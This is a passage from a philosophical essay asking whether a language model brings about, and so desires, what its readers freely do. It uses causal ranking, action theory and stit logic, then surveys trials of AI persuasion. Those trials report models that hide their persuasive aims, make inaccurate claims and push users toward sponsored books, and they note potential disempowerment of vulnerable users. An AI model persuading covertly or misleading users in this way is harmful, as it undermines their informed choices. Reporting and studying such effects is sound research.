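- **BT:** Bob throws the cigarette.
- **F:** There is a fire.

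The equations are AS = AN, BT = max(BC, BM, 1 − AS) and F = min(AS, BT). They mean that Anne spills the petrol if she is negligent. Bob throws the cigarette if he is careless or malicious, or if no petrol has been spilled. The fire starts if Anne spills the petrol and Bob throws the cigarette.

Halpern and Hitchcock rank the three faults from least to most abnormal: Bob's carelessness, Anne's negligence, and Bob's malice. This ordering comes from the law's scale of fault, on which intending harm is worse than negligence.

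Suppose first that Bob is careless. The witness for Anne's negligence is a world in which she is careful, Bob is still careless, and nothing burns. The witness for Bob's carelessness is a world in which he pays attention but Anne is still negligent. Anne's witness is more normal because its only fault is Bob's carelessness, which is milder than her negligence, so her negligence ranks higher as a cause.

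If Bob is malicious, the witness for Anne's negligence still contains his malice, the worst fault on the list, while the witness for his malice contains only her negligence. This reverses the order, so Bob's malice ranks above Anne's negligence as a cause.

Anne's behaviour and its connection to the fire are the same in both versions. Her negligence is a cause in both, because a world without it is more normal than what actually happened. Bob's malice only moves her negligence down the ranking, which differs from the legal rule the theory is supposed to capture.

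### The petition in the same terms

A model of the petition case needs four variables. Let A = 1 if the chatbot advises signing, C = 1 if the woman cares about the library, D = 1 if she decides to sign, and S = 1 if her signature appears on the petition. The equations are D = min(A, C) and S = D. All four variables are 1.

The first equation means only that this woman, in these circumstances, would not have decided to sign if either the advice or her concern for libraries had been absent. It does not imply that everyone who likes libraries follows a chatbot's advice. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open whether such equations describe causal mechanisms or summarise what would have happened. Even someone who thinks that free decisions are uncaused could accept the equation as a summary.

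The ranking depends on what is normal. Suppose that many people in the town care about the library, but chatbots rarely recommend petitions. The witness for the advice is a world in which the chatbot does not mention the petition, and the woman still cares about the library but does not sign. That world is more normal than the actual one, so the advice is a cause.

Her decision is also a cause, and it ties with the advice, because the most normal world in which she does not decide to sign is the one in which she never receives the advice. Her caring does not count as a cause, just as oxygen does not, because a world in which she receives the advice but doesn't care is less normal than the actual one.

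Now reverse the assumptions. Suppose that chatbots recommend this petition to everyone, and hardly anyone cares about the library. The equations are unchanged, but the results are very different:

| Candidate cause | Advice is rare, caring is common | Advice is routine, caring is rare |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's advice | Joint first | Not a cause |
| The woman's caring | Not a cause | Joint first |
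| The woman's decision | Joint first | Joint first |

In the second column, a world without the advice contains two oddities, a silent chatbot and a woman who cares, while the actual world contains only one. The witness for the advice is therefore too abnormal to count. So the theory can remove an earlier act from the list of causes altogether, not just lower it in the ranking as it does with Anne. Here it removes the advice because the advice was routine, not because the woman's decision was free, since her decision is equally free in both columns.

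The case of the threatening letters works like the case of Bob's malice. If A = 1 when she receives the advice about a petition, M = 1 when she is malicious, and L = 1 when she sends the letters, then L = min(A, M). The advice and the malice are both causes of the letters, but the malice ranks higher because it is more abnormal.

### Whether desire should depend on norms

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that the equations are objective, since anyone could in principle test them by intervening. They see judging which event actually caused an outcome as a more specialised activity, concerned with assigning responsibility afterwards, and call it "the wrong place to look for objectivity". This is their reply to critics who might object that causation is objective and shouldn't change with people's rules and expectations.

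That view of causal judgement is reasonable, but it makes the ranking a poor guide to desire. To find out whether the chatbot has the disposition that Stalnaker's theory requires, we need to know what it would write in different circumstances and what would happen as a result. Structural equations can represent facts like these, which are separate from whether the advice was proper or expected.

Suppose the company that runs the chatbot adopts a rule against recommending petitions but forgets to apply it to the software. The same advice now breaks a rule, so people would probably rate it as more of a cause, even though the chatbot's dispositions have not changed.

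Rules do have this effect in experiments. In a story by Knobe and Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, leaving the receptionist without one to take a message. Halpern and Hitchcock report a later version by Sytsma and colleagues, in which people gave the professor 4.05 out of 7 for causing the problem if professors were not supposed to take pens, but 3.0 if they were allowed to. The assistant's rating rose from 2.51 to 3.53.

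In the example of the neighbour and the flowers, the ranking need not follow what she wanted. If she promised to water them and forgot, her failure ranks as a cause, although she did not want them to die. Her failure may not rank as a cause at all if she made no promise, even if she stayed away because she hoped they would die.

A defender of the ranking could point to the word "tend" in Stalnaker's definition. An act that produces an outcome only through a freak combination of circumstances does not *tend* to produce it, so applying the definition seems to require some idea of what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case from 1877, shows why this view is attractive. A lit match ignited a cask of rum, the ship burned, the insurer Lloyd's lost a great deal of money, and a ruined insurance executive killed himself. The match ranks low as a cause of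 his death because it could lead to it only if there was rum nearby, other material to burn, an insurance policy and an executive who was already unstable.

This is a good reason to consider what usually happens, but not what ought to happen. It also gives free choices no special place. A woman who cares about a library and signs after reading good reasons to do so is acting much as expected, so her choice does little to make the connection fragile, and an unlikely gust of wind could make it more so.

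The experiments on intention raise the same difficulty as the courts' rule about intended consequences for anyone who would rather rely on ordinary causal judgement. If people judge the chatbot's role as they judged Adam's and the government's, we would have to decide whether the chatbot intended the signature before we could say how far the chatbot caused it.

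## Acting through other people: what "bringing about" requires

Step 4 of the argument from intervening choice moves from causation to action. According to this step, if a reader's free choice breaks the causal connection between a model's text and an outcome, the model did not bring the outcome about. Even someone who accepts step 3 needs a further reason to accept step 4, because "bring about" may cover more than an unbroken causal connection. Philosophers of action have long debated what people can do through each other, and logicians have proved a theorem that seems to support step 4.

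### Doing one thing by doing another

People do some things directly, such as winking or raising an arm. Kelley (2022), in *How to Perform a Nonbasic Action*, follows the usual practice of calling these basic actions. A nonbasic action is one that a person performs by doing something else, such as voting by raising an arm or lighting a room by flipping a switch. Producing text is the closest a language model comes to a basic action. It does everything else, such as advising the woman to sign the library petition, by producing text.

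Joel Feinberg used the term *accordion effect* for the way we can describe an action by more or fewer of its consequences. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, retells his example, in which Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him, as if we were stretching an accordion. Donald Davidson put the idea more generally: "an agent causes what his actions cause".

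Davidson thought that describing an action by its effects does not add another action. Suppose a queen kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has poured it, she has nothing left to do, even though the king is still alive. Her killing him is the same event as her moving her hand, described by one of its effects. So if a model brings about a signature, it does so just by writing, even though it was doing nothing when the woman picked up her pen.

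Davidson, however, applied the accordion effect only to agents who are doing something intentional under some description. If an officer presses a button to order tea and it fires a torpedo that sinks a ship, he has sunk the ship. He hasn't if a wave threw him against the button. So the accordion effect applies to a model's acts only if the model writes intentionally. Some philosophers doubt that it does, for reasons that have nothing to do with readers.

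### Killing, signing and bringing about

Davidson also considered cases where the effect comes through somebody else's action. Suppose Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford, and Smith shoots him intentionally. Davidson was sure that Jones did not *shoot* Clifford, but he thought we might or might not say that Jones *killed* him. Either way, if Jones's action caused the death, then Jones caused it. Davidson saw that someone could deny this by claiming that causation does not pass along a chain of this sort. But that claim is step 3 again, and Davidson gave no independent reason to believe it.

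Feinberg's version of the accordion effect depends more on vocabulary. Michael Bratman pointed out that it requires a specific verb for causing the effect, such as "kill" for causing a death. English has no such verb for causing an accident, so Feinberg's version does not apply to a driver who runs a red light and causes one. Bratman found this restriction artificial. Fockner explains it by Feinberg's purpose, which was to show that many sentences about what people did contain a hidden claim about causation. For example, "Peter killed Paul" contains the claim that Peter caused Paul's death but does not state it explicitly. On this reading, Feinberg worked backwards from descriptions to causes, and Davidson worked forwards from actions to consequences. The lack of an English verb meaning "to cause to sign" would then not limit what advisers can do.

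Kelley better explains why some verbs seem to exclude an intermediary. On Kelley's account, a person's actions must be movements of her own body or mind. If Riley tells a joke over the phone and somebody else in the room happens to laugh, the laughter isn't Riley's action, and wouldn't be however much control Riley had over it. It is an effect of what Riley did, and Kelley's rule is meant to separate an agent's further actions from such effects.

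Kelley also describes *causal verbs*, which mean doing something to cause a certain type of event. "Raise" may be one. If Atika's arm is paralysed but she has a remote control that moves it, she can raise her arm by pressing a button. "Whistle" is not a causal verb, because if the remote made Atika whistle, pressing the button would cause the whistling but would not be part of it.

Like "whistle", "sign" requires some movement by the person who does it. "Kill" is a causal verb, but many speakers hesitate to say that someone killed a person if somebody else fired the gun. "Bring about" hardly restricts how the effect is produced. A mediator can bring about a settlement between two companies, although each has to decide to accept it, and even a flood can bring about a famine. So the model can have brought about a signature without having signed anything, and ordinary usage doesn't support step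 4.

### When another agent is part of the mechanism

A defender of step 4 might instead appeal to puzzles about causal chains that pass through a second person. These puzzles arise for the *causal theory of action*, which says that an intentional action is a bodily movement caused by a mental state, usually an intention, that makes sense of the movement.

The difficulty is that a mental state can cause the right movement in the wrong way. In Davidson's best-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he did not do so intentionally. One common remedy is to require *sensitivity*: the movement must respond to the details of what the agent intends. The climber's trembling hand does not respond in this way.

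Aguilar's *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* describes a case, devised by the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke, that satisfies this requirement but still seems wrong. A neurophysiologist reads a patient's intention directly from her brain and then decides to stimulate her nerves so that her body moves exactly as she intended. Peacocke denies that the movement is her action, because she did not originate it.

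The philosopher John Bishop calls this chain *heteromesial* because it runs from an agent's intention to matching behaviour through the intentional action of a second agent. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) reports that Bishop thinks it is "wholly up to the neurophysiologist" how the patient's body moves in such a case. This holds even if the neurophysiologist has a general policy of giving patients the movements they intend.

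The idea is appealing for step 4 because whether a signature appears on the petition is up to the woman, even if she generally follows good advice. If the neurophysiologist's decision means the patient did not move her arm, perhaps the woman's decision means the model did not bring about the signature.

But a second agent doesn't always have this effect. Bishop also imagines an assistant who intentionally holds the wires that connect a patient's nerves. The causal chain runs through the assistant's action, yet the patient seems to move her own arm, since the assistant only does the job of a piece of nerve. Peacocke would exclude every chain that runs through another person's intentions, including this one. Aguilar objects that this is arbitrary, because the causal theory otherwise treats actions as links in a chain, just like wires and nerves.

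Bishop distinguishes the two cases by where feedback goes. Someone reaching for a cup adjusts the movement as she goes along, using information about where her hand is. When the assistant holds the wires, this information returns to the patient's brain. In Peacocke's case, it goes to the neurophysiologist, if it goes to anyone. Bishop therefore gives three conditions that he thinks are necessary and sufficient for a basic intentional action:

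- The agent has an intention to do the thing.
- This intention causes the matching behaviour through a sensitive mechanism.
- Any feedback in the mechanism goes to the agent's own central mental processes, if it goes to anybody's.

Aguilar thinks this fails. Suppose the neurophysiologist receives the information about the patient's movements and passes it on to the patient's brain. The patient now has the feedback, but the neurophysiologist is still deciding how her body moves. Bishop can hardly deny that a second person could relay this information, since he allows the assistant to relay signals from the brain to the body.

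Aguilar adds that feedback could come from outside the body. A patient might try to control her arm using visual information from mirrors and fake images, and her arm might happen to move as she intends. She would then meet Bishop's conditions by luck. Bishop could require the information to come from the movement itself, but then he would have to explain what makes information come from its source in the right way, a hard problem in the theory of knowledge. Aguilar also asks whether the intention that starts a movement is the same one that guides it to the end, and finds no answer in Bishop's account.

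Buckareff uses heteromesial chains in a debate about free will. Derk Pereboom imagines that neuroscientists press a button to make a man called Plum reason more selfishly, which ensures that he decides to murder Ms White. Pereboom thinks Plum is not responsible for the decision, and argues that an ordinary person whose decision has deterministic natural causes is not relevantly different. Buckareff replies that the cases differ greatly because a second agent intervenes directly in Plum's brain with the power to ensure the result. In his view, Plum exercises no intentional agency, whereas ordinary natural causes leave a person's agency intact. He adds that the intermediary could also be a device implanted to carry out somebody's intentions, with the same effect.

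Buckareff's argument covers only direct manipulation of the brain, whereas the woman read the model's reasons and thought about them. The argument therefore does not imply that we should doubt whether she acted. If advice were like pressing that button, we would have to doubt that she acted, which step 4 requires.

A distinction Aguilar draws in a note shows why none of these puzzles supports step 4. He separates cases of *prosthetic agents* from *interpersonal interactions*, a category he takes from Hart and Honoré. With a prosthetic agent, one person's intentional action helps produce another person's *basic* action. In an interpersonal interaction, the chain starts with one agent's basic action and ends with another's. The neurophysiologist and the assistant are prosthetic agents. The petition is an interpersonal interaction, because the text is complete before the woman reads it.

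A language model could also have a prosthetic agent, such as a clerk who looks at the model's probabilities for each next word and decides whether to type the most likely one. We could reasonably doubt whether the resulting text was the model's doing, and Bishop and Peacocke's disagreement would bear directly on that doubt. The woman with the petition has no such role in producing the advice.

Even in Peacocke's case, the verdict is only that the patient did not perform the movement as a basic action. Bishop says that such a second agent leaves the first with "at best, only indirect control". But a patient who knew about the neurophysiologist's policy could form an intention in order to get her arm moved, much as she might ask a tall friend to take a book off a shelf. Her control would be indirect, but she would still have brought about the movement.

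### A theorem about seeing to it

Step 4 gets much better support from *stit logic*, the logic of sentences saying that an agent "sees to it that" something is so. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu set out the theory in their book *Facing the Future* (2001). Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, give a compact version based on that book. It uses four ideas:

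- **Moments.** Moments form a tree. Each one has a single past but may have many possible futures.
- **Histories.** A history is a complete path through the tree, or one full way for the world to go. Many histories can pass through the same moment.
- **Choice cells.** At each moment, an agent's options divide the histories passing through that moment into non-overlapping groups, called cells. By acting, the agent limits the future to one cell, without selecting a particular history inside it.
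- **Independence of agents.** If we take one cell for each agent at a given moment, there is always at least one history that belongs to all of them.

*Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains independence informally: no agent can, by acting, deprive other agents of choices available to them. This applies to simultaneous choices. Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, discuss an apparent exception, in which one musketeer can spend the group's few coins on a debt and another can spend them on meals. Belnap and Perloff answer that if both musketeers choose at once, they can't each have the power to settle the matter alone.

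A statement is *settled* at a moment if it is true on every history passing through that moment. In *Chellas* stit, named after the logician Brian Chellas, an agent sees to it that p if p is true on every history in the cell she chooses. Everyone therefore trivially sees to whatever is already settled. The stricter *deliberative* stit also requires that p not be settled, so that the agent's choice makes a difference.

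Now suppose that there are two agents, a and b, and that at some moment a sees to it that b sees to it that p. It follows that p was already settled:

1. Take any history through that moment and call it k. The aim is to show that p is true on k.
2. One of b's choice cells contains k. By independence, this cell has at least one history in common with the cell that a has chosen. Call that history j.
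3. Since j is in a's chosen cell, b sees to it that p on j.
4. So p is true on every history in b's cell containing j. That is also the cell containing k, so p is true on k.
5. Since k could have been any history through the moment, p is true on all of them. In other words, p was settled.

Belnap and Perloff illustrate the proof with a picture borrowed from John von Neumann. Agent a picks a row in a grid, agent b picks a column, and the cell where they meet shows the outcome. If a's row guarantees that b's column guarantees p, then p must hold throughout every column the row crosses. A row crosses every column, so p holds in every cell.

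The converse is also true, because everyone trivially sees to what is settled. So for two agents a and b, "a sees to it that b sees to it that p" means the same as "p is settled", and Balbiani and colleagues use this equivalence to define "settled". In the deliberative sense, a cannot see to it that b sees to it that p, because p would have to be both settled and not settled.

### When the second agent chooses later

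The woman decides after the model has finished writing, so the independence of simultaneous choices does not apply. An earlier choice can restrict a later one. But stit theory has another principle for this case, which *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) calls "no choice between undivided histories". If two histories are still undivided at the next moment, nobody's action now can realise one and exclude the other.

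Suppose the model finishes its advice before the woman decides. She can choose either way, so she signs in some of the histories that pass through the moment of her decision and not in others. These histories are identical until she decides, and the model cannot choose between them when it writes. The cell that the model selects must therefore contain all of them or none. If it contains all of them, it includes some in which she does not sign, so the model has not guaranteed her signature.

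Belnap and Perloff reach the same result with a definition that covers both simultaneous and later choices. They say an agent sees to it that Q if an earlier choice of hers guaranteed Q and Q could have failed to happen. They prove that, in this sense, one agent can never see to it that another agent sees to something.

The theorem is compatible with people limiting what others can do. In an example Belnap and Perloff take from *The Three Musketeers*, the Count de Wardes sees to it that Madame Bonacieux misses a rendezvous by having her kidnapped. He can guarantee that she does not do something by taking away her opportunity to do it. But nobody can guarantee that another person will take a particular option while she still has a real alternative.

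If bringing something about means seeing to it in this sense, step 4 is correct. It doesn't depend on step 3, since the proof does not mention causation and would hold even if the advice caused the signature. But seeing to something in this deliberative sense requires an open future. In a deterministic world, only one history passes through each moment, so everything is already settled and nobody sees to anything. A compatibilist such as Dretske therefore has no reason to accept this as an account of action.

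The theory also cannot represent the difference that the model's advice made in the petition case. Belnap and Perloff say that a group *strictly* sees to something if its members' choices together guarantee it and no smaller part of the group would have been enough. The four musketeers might scrape together ten coins in this way. The woman could have signed without the model's advice, so she guarantees her signature by herself, and the two of them do not strictly see to it together. But we are supposing that she would not have signed without the advice. Stit logic leaves this out because it represents what she could have done, not what she would have done.

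### Guaranteeing and tending

Belnap and Perloff call stit an approximation to the everyday phrase "sees to it that", and they accept Chellas's remark that it would be "bizarre to deny" that one agent can see to it that another sees to something. They take the theorem to show that such sentences must mean something other than that the first agent guarantees what the second does, and they offer three possible meanings.

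The first is that one agent creates an obligation for another. When the queen orders d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamonds, she guarantees that he is *obliged* to do so, but not that he will. A chatbot's recommendation doesn't oblige anyone to sign a petition, so this meaning does not fit advice. Many people give advice because they hope that somebody will take it, though Belnap and Perloff deny that the point of advice is to cause action. They quote the musketeer Aramis, who says that people generally ask for advice only in order not to follow it, or else to have someone to blame, but his remark is weak support for their claim.

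Another possibility is a forced choice. Cardinal Richelieu ensures that Monsieur Bonacieux either agrees to spy on his wife or returns to his cell, but Bonacieux chooses which. Threats and traps work this way, but the woman reading about her library is free to close the chat and think no more about it.

The remaining meaning concerns probability, and it fits the petition well. Kitty, a maid in the novel, behaves provocatively so that d'Artagnan will seduce her. She can't guarantee that he will, since it is his choice, but Belnap and Perloff say she can guarantee that he is highly *likely* to. In the same way, the model might see to it that the woman will probably sign.

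They also point out that people seldom guarantee the outcomes they are said to bring about, even when nobody else is involved. Guns jam, letters get lost, and bridges collapse. In Blomberg's comparison, Stringer's plan might have failed whether he used a gun or told Omar the truth. If bringing about required a guarantee, Stringer could not bring about the death in either case, and Omar's free choice would not explain why.

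Stalnaker's theory of desire does not ask for a guarantee. It asks only that the agent's acts would *tend* to produce the desired outcome, given true beliefs. Suppose that 30 in 100 readers like the woman would sign after reading the model's advice, compared with 10 in 100 who would sign without it. The two standards are then very different:

| Standard | What it requires | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
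| Guaranteeing | Every reader signs after the advice | No, because 70 in 100 do not |
| Tending, as raised probability | More readers sign with the advice than without it | Yes, 30 in 100 against 10 in 100 |

An act should count as tending to bring about an outcome if it makes that outcome more likely than it would otherwise have been. A stricter reading of "tend" would require the act to make the outcome likely, so advice that persuades 30 readers in 100 would fail. This reading would exclude too many human desires. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week wants to win, although each ticket will almost certainly lose, and a novelist may send a manuscript to forty publishers in the hope that one accepts it.

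Making an outcome more likely is not enough to show a desire for it. The advice also makes the woman more likely to miss her bus, and nobody would infer that the model wanted that. But the same problem arises for a person who makes a noise while mending a roof, so it has nothing to do with free choices.

The stit theorem is therefore compatible with what Stalnaker's theory requires. The theorem rules out guaranteeing what another person freely chooses, but people can act in ways that tend to produce a choice without guaranteeing it. Even a libertarian who thinks that free acts have no causes can accept this, as long as she agrees with Doyle that earlier events can raise the probability of a free act.

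### Candidates, teachers and hosts

Defending step 4 by insisting that nobody brings about what another person freely chooses would have implausible results for people as well as for models. A candidate could not bring about her own election, because every vote she needs is somebody else's decision. A teacher could not get his pupils to keep reading after they leave school, and a host could not get her friends to come to dinner. Sometimes other people's freedom is part of what we want. A candidate who hoped for the voters' support would be dismayed to learn that soldiers had marched them to the polls.

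Step 4 implies that these people's successes are no evidence of what they wanted, which is odd. On the dispositional theory of desire, it even implies that the candidate does not want to win. If nothing she does could count as bringing about a victory, she has no disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring one about. The defender can avoid this only by giving up step 4 or the dispositional theory. But the argument needs that theory to support step 1, the claim that outcomes are evidence of desire when a system brings them about.

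The defender could reply that, strictly speaking, the candidate wants only what she controls, such as giving good speeches. We can test this by telling her that a duller speech would win more votes. If she switches, she cares more about votes than about the quality of her speeches. A candidate who refuses may care more about the speech, but we have no reason to think all candidates are like that.

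The Valentine's Day party in the simulated town of Smallville shows the difficulty especially clearly, because we can change the guests without changing the host. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain that each resident stores its observations in a written list called a memory stream, and a language model scores each observation for importance. The resident draws general conclusions from its memories and plans each day, revising the plan if something unexpected happens.

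The host's important memories and its goal of planning a party both went into this process. On the interpretationist view, the reason to attribute a desire to the host is that little else connects its many conversations with other residents or explains why the party gradually took shape.

Suppose we keep the host's program the same but replace the other residents with people who type their replies. Each guest makes a free and informed decision to come. According to step 4, the host no longer brings about the party, although it sends the same invitations and gets the same answers. On the dispositional theory, it would therefore no longer want a party. But the host may have no way of telling that anything has changed, and whether a program has a desire can hardly depend on whether the messages it receives come from another program or from a person.

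This comparison doesn't assume that the host really wanted a party. Philosophers who deny that such programs are agents will say that it wanted nothing in either version. But it is hard to believe that it wanted a party in the first version and not in the second, where the guests were people.

The defender's best reply is that we have other evidence of what people want. The candidate tells her friends she hopes to win, lies awake worrying about the polls, and is overjoyed on election night. We would know she wanted to win even if she had lost badly, so the votes were not our evidence. With a language model, the defender continues, we have much less to go on. We don't know whether it can feel joy or disappointment, and it may say it wants something only because people write such things. The outcomes would have to be nearly all our evidence, and they are not good enough for that.

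It is true that winning an election is weak evidence of having wanted to win, because people who stood reluctantly sometimes win too. But this is a point in favour of step 5. It no longer supports step 4, because the candidate may have brought about her victory whether or not she wanted it.

People and models also differ less sharply than the reply suggests. Some philosophers, including T. M. Scanlon and Neil Sinhababu, think that a desire directs attention towards what is relevant to it, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that Smallville's residents consult their goals when deciding which new observations to attend to. Pleasure is a harder test for a model to pass, but a model that fails it would also fail if it had no readers.

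We can sometimes infer what someone wants without knowing what they feel. Suppose that anonymous leaflets against a bridge toll appear in a town every week. When the council proposes exempting residents, the writer attacks the exemption in the next leaflet. When the council votes to abandon the toll, the leaflets stop. It would be reasonable to conclude that the writer wanted the toll gone, even though nobody has met the writer or heard them express a wish, and only the councillors' free votes ended the toll.

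## How far AI text moves its readers, and how free their choices are

The figures of 30 and 10 readers in 100 were only an illustration, but large trials now provide real ones. Researchers randomly assign participants to have either a persuasive conversation with a chatbot or a conversation with one about an unrelated topic.

Some trials measure opinions, others rely on people's reports of what they intend to do or have done, and a few record what people actually do. Only the last kind measures intervening choices directly, and its results don't always match those of the other two.

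### Opinions and voting intentions

The largest set of trials is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which asked 76,977 UK adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after talking to one of 19 language models. The researchers instructed every model to persuade people of a particular view, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. The average set-up moved people 9.4 points further than the control group, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them 15.9 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained.

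Lin, Czarnek and colleagues studied voters in three national elections. Before the 2024 American presidential election, they had 2,306 people each talk to a model that argued for one of the candidates, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. Trump supporters who talked to a model arguing for Harris moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* reports. In Canada and Poland, the shifts were about ten points.

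The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. David Rand, a senior author, told AFP that about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched, and about one in 25 in the United States, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

All these participants had a conversation designed to persuade them, which is rare in everyday life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use by getting 3,160 American voters to adopt a new chatbot as their assistant. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation.

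This moved the group's opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a specific payment. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved another group by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The main obstacle was lack of opportunity, since 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy.

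### What people did

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the model's advice. The model also gave the control group advice about their hobbies, and 59.5% of them said they had followed it.

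The 16-point difference is a better guide to the model's influence than the headline figure of 75.6%, but it is imperfect because the two groups received different sorts of advice. The study also relied on people's own accounts of what they had done, and some participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

The closest match to the library petition is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), in which models tried to persuade people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as protecting trees and letting asylum seekers work. The conversations averaged about seven minutes. Participants counted as having signed only if they opened the petition's website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button. In a first trial with 8,000 responses,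 the conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than the control group. In a second, with 9,950 responses, the difference was 19.7 points.

The effects on opinion did not predict these effects on behaviour. The versions of the conversation that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that most increased signing. The conversations increased support mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among people who had.

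In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI model raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for a conversation with a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

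*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that talking to an AI adviser made no difference to donations, although participants found it more convincing than a human adviser. This chatbot advised people on a decision, whereas the Save the Children chatbot had instructions to raise money, which may explain why only the second affected donations.

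A shopping experiment makes it possible to apply the but-for test to a whole group. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as "sponsored". When a chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When it tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2% did.

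So of every 61 people who chose a sponsored book after persuasion, at least 34 would not have chosen one if the chatbot had stayed neutral. The persuasion was a but-for cause of most of these choices, although nobody can tell which ones.

### Whether readers' acts are expectable

Feinberg's principle that expectable acts tend not to break a causal connection doesn't specify how likely an act must be to count as expectable. The petition trials leave little doubt that some extra signatures are expectable in a large group. If the effect in the second trial held for 10,000 similar conversations, there would be about 1,970 extra signatures.

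This is harder to say about one reader. An effect of 19.7 points means that, on balance, the conversation leads about 20 people in 100 to sign who otherwise would not have, and makes no difference to the other 80. If "expectable" means that the act more likely than not happened because of the advice, few individual signatures would qualify. But on du Bois-Pedain's reading of Feinberg, the act need only be the sort of thing people do, and signing a petition for a library one already cares about easily passes that test.

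The trials support a much weaker claim about acts that require much effort or sacrifice, or that go against what a person already believes. Signing a petition takes a minute, and the researchers paid participants to have the conversation. Velez and colleagues' results suggest that a model working a cause into everyday conversations would have far less influence, at least on opinions.

### Informed choices

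False statements are the most obvious way AI text can keep readers from knowing things that matter to their decisions. In the trials on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims. The average set-up produced 5.6 claims per conversation, about one of them (16%) inaccurate. The most persuasive set-ups produced 22.1 per conversation, six or seven of them (29.7%) inaccurate.

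Readers seem to be bad at noticing false claims. In the experiments that compared models with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". A reader can therefore be misinformed and have no reason to doubt that she is making up her own mind on good evidence.

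Not every false claim matters. If the model gets the year of the library's opening wrong, the woman still knows what she needs to know about the petition, but not if it invents the plan to close on Saturdays. Counting errors doesn't distinguish between these mistakes. Some evidence suggests that errors were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive. Many readers who received a false claim might have made the same decision without it.

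A reader may also not know that the model is trying to persuade her. In *Field*, the court thought that a hidden purpose made a decision uninformed, and the models in the petition trials had instructions to hide theirs. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment, one group received a warning that the chatbot would promote certain books, and saw the word "Sponsored" beside them. In that group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, which was not reliably lower than the 61.2% in the group without a warning.

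Before the researchers explained the experiment, participants could keep their book or exchange it for a dollar, and between 30% and 39% in each group kept it. They could choose again after the explanation. The share keeping their book then fell by about five points in the groups that had faced persuasion, so learning the hidden purpose did not change the minds of most people who had wanted their book.

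Knowing a text's purpose can make readers harder to persuade, though. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. But Lin and colleagues' participants knew that a model was trying to persuade them, according to Nature Asia, and many still changed their views. Whether a hidden purpose makes a decision uninformed seems to depend on whether the particular reader would have decided differently if she had known about it.

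### Free choices

None of these trials exposed people to threats, and researchers can't ethically push vulnerable people towards harm, so evidence about pressure and vulnerability has to come from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

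They looked for signs of *disempowerment*, which they define as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that are not authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. Because transcripts rarely show what a person truly values, the researchers mainly rated a conversation's *potential* to disempower someone, and separately recorded signs of actual disempowerment, such as regret.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
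|---|---|
| A severely vulnerable user, for instance in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user's beliefs had become distorted | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

The last two figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following advice may never tell the chatbot. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of them with severely vulnerable users.

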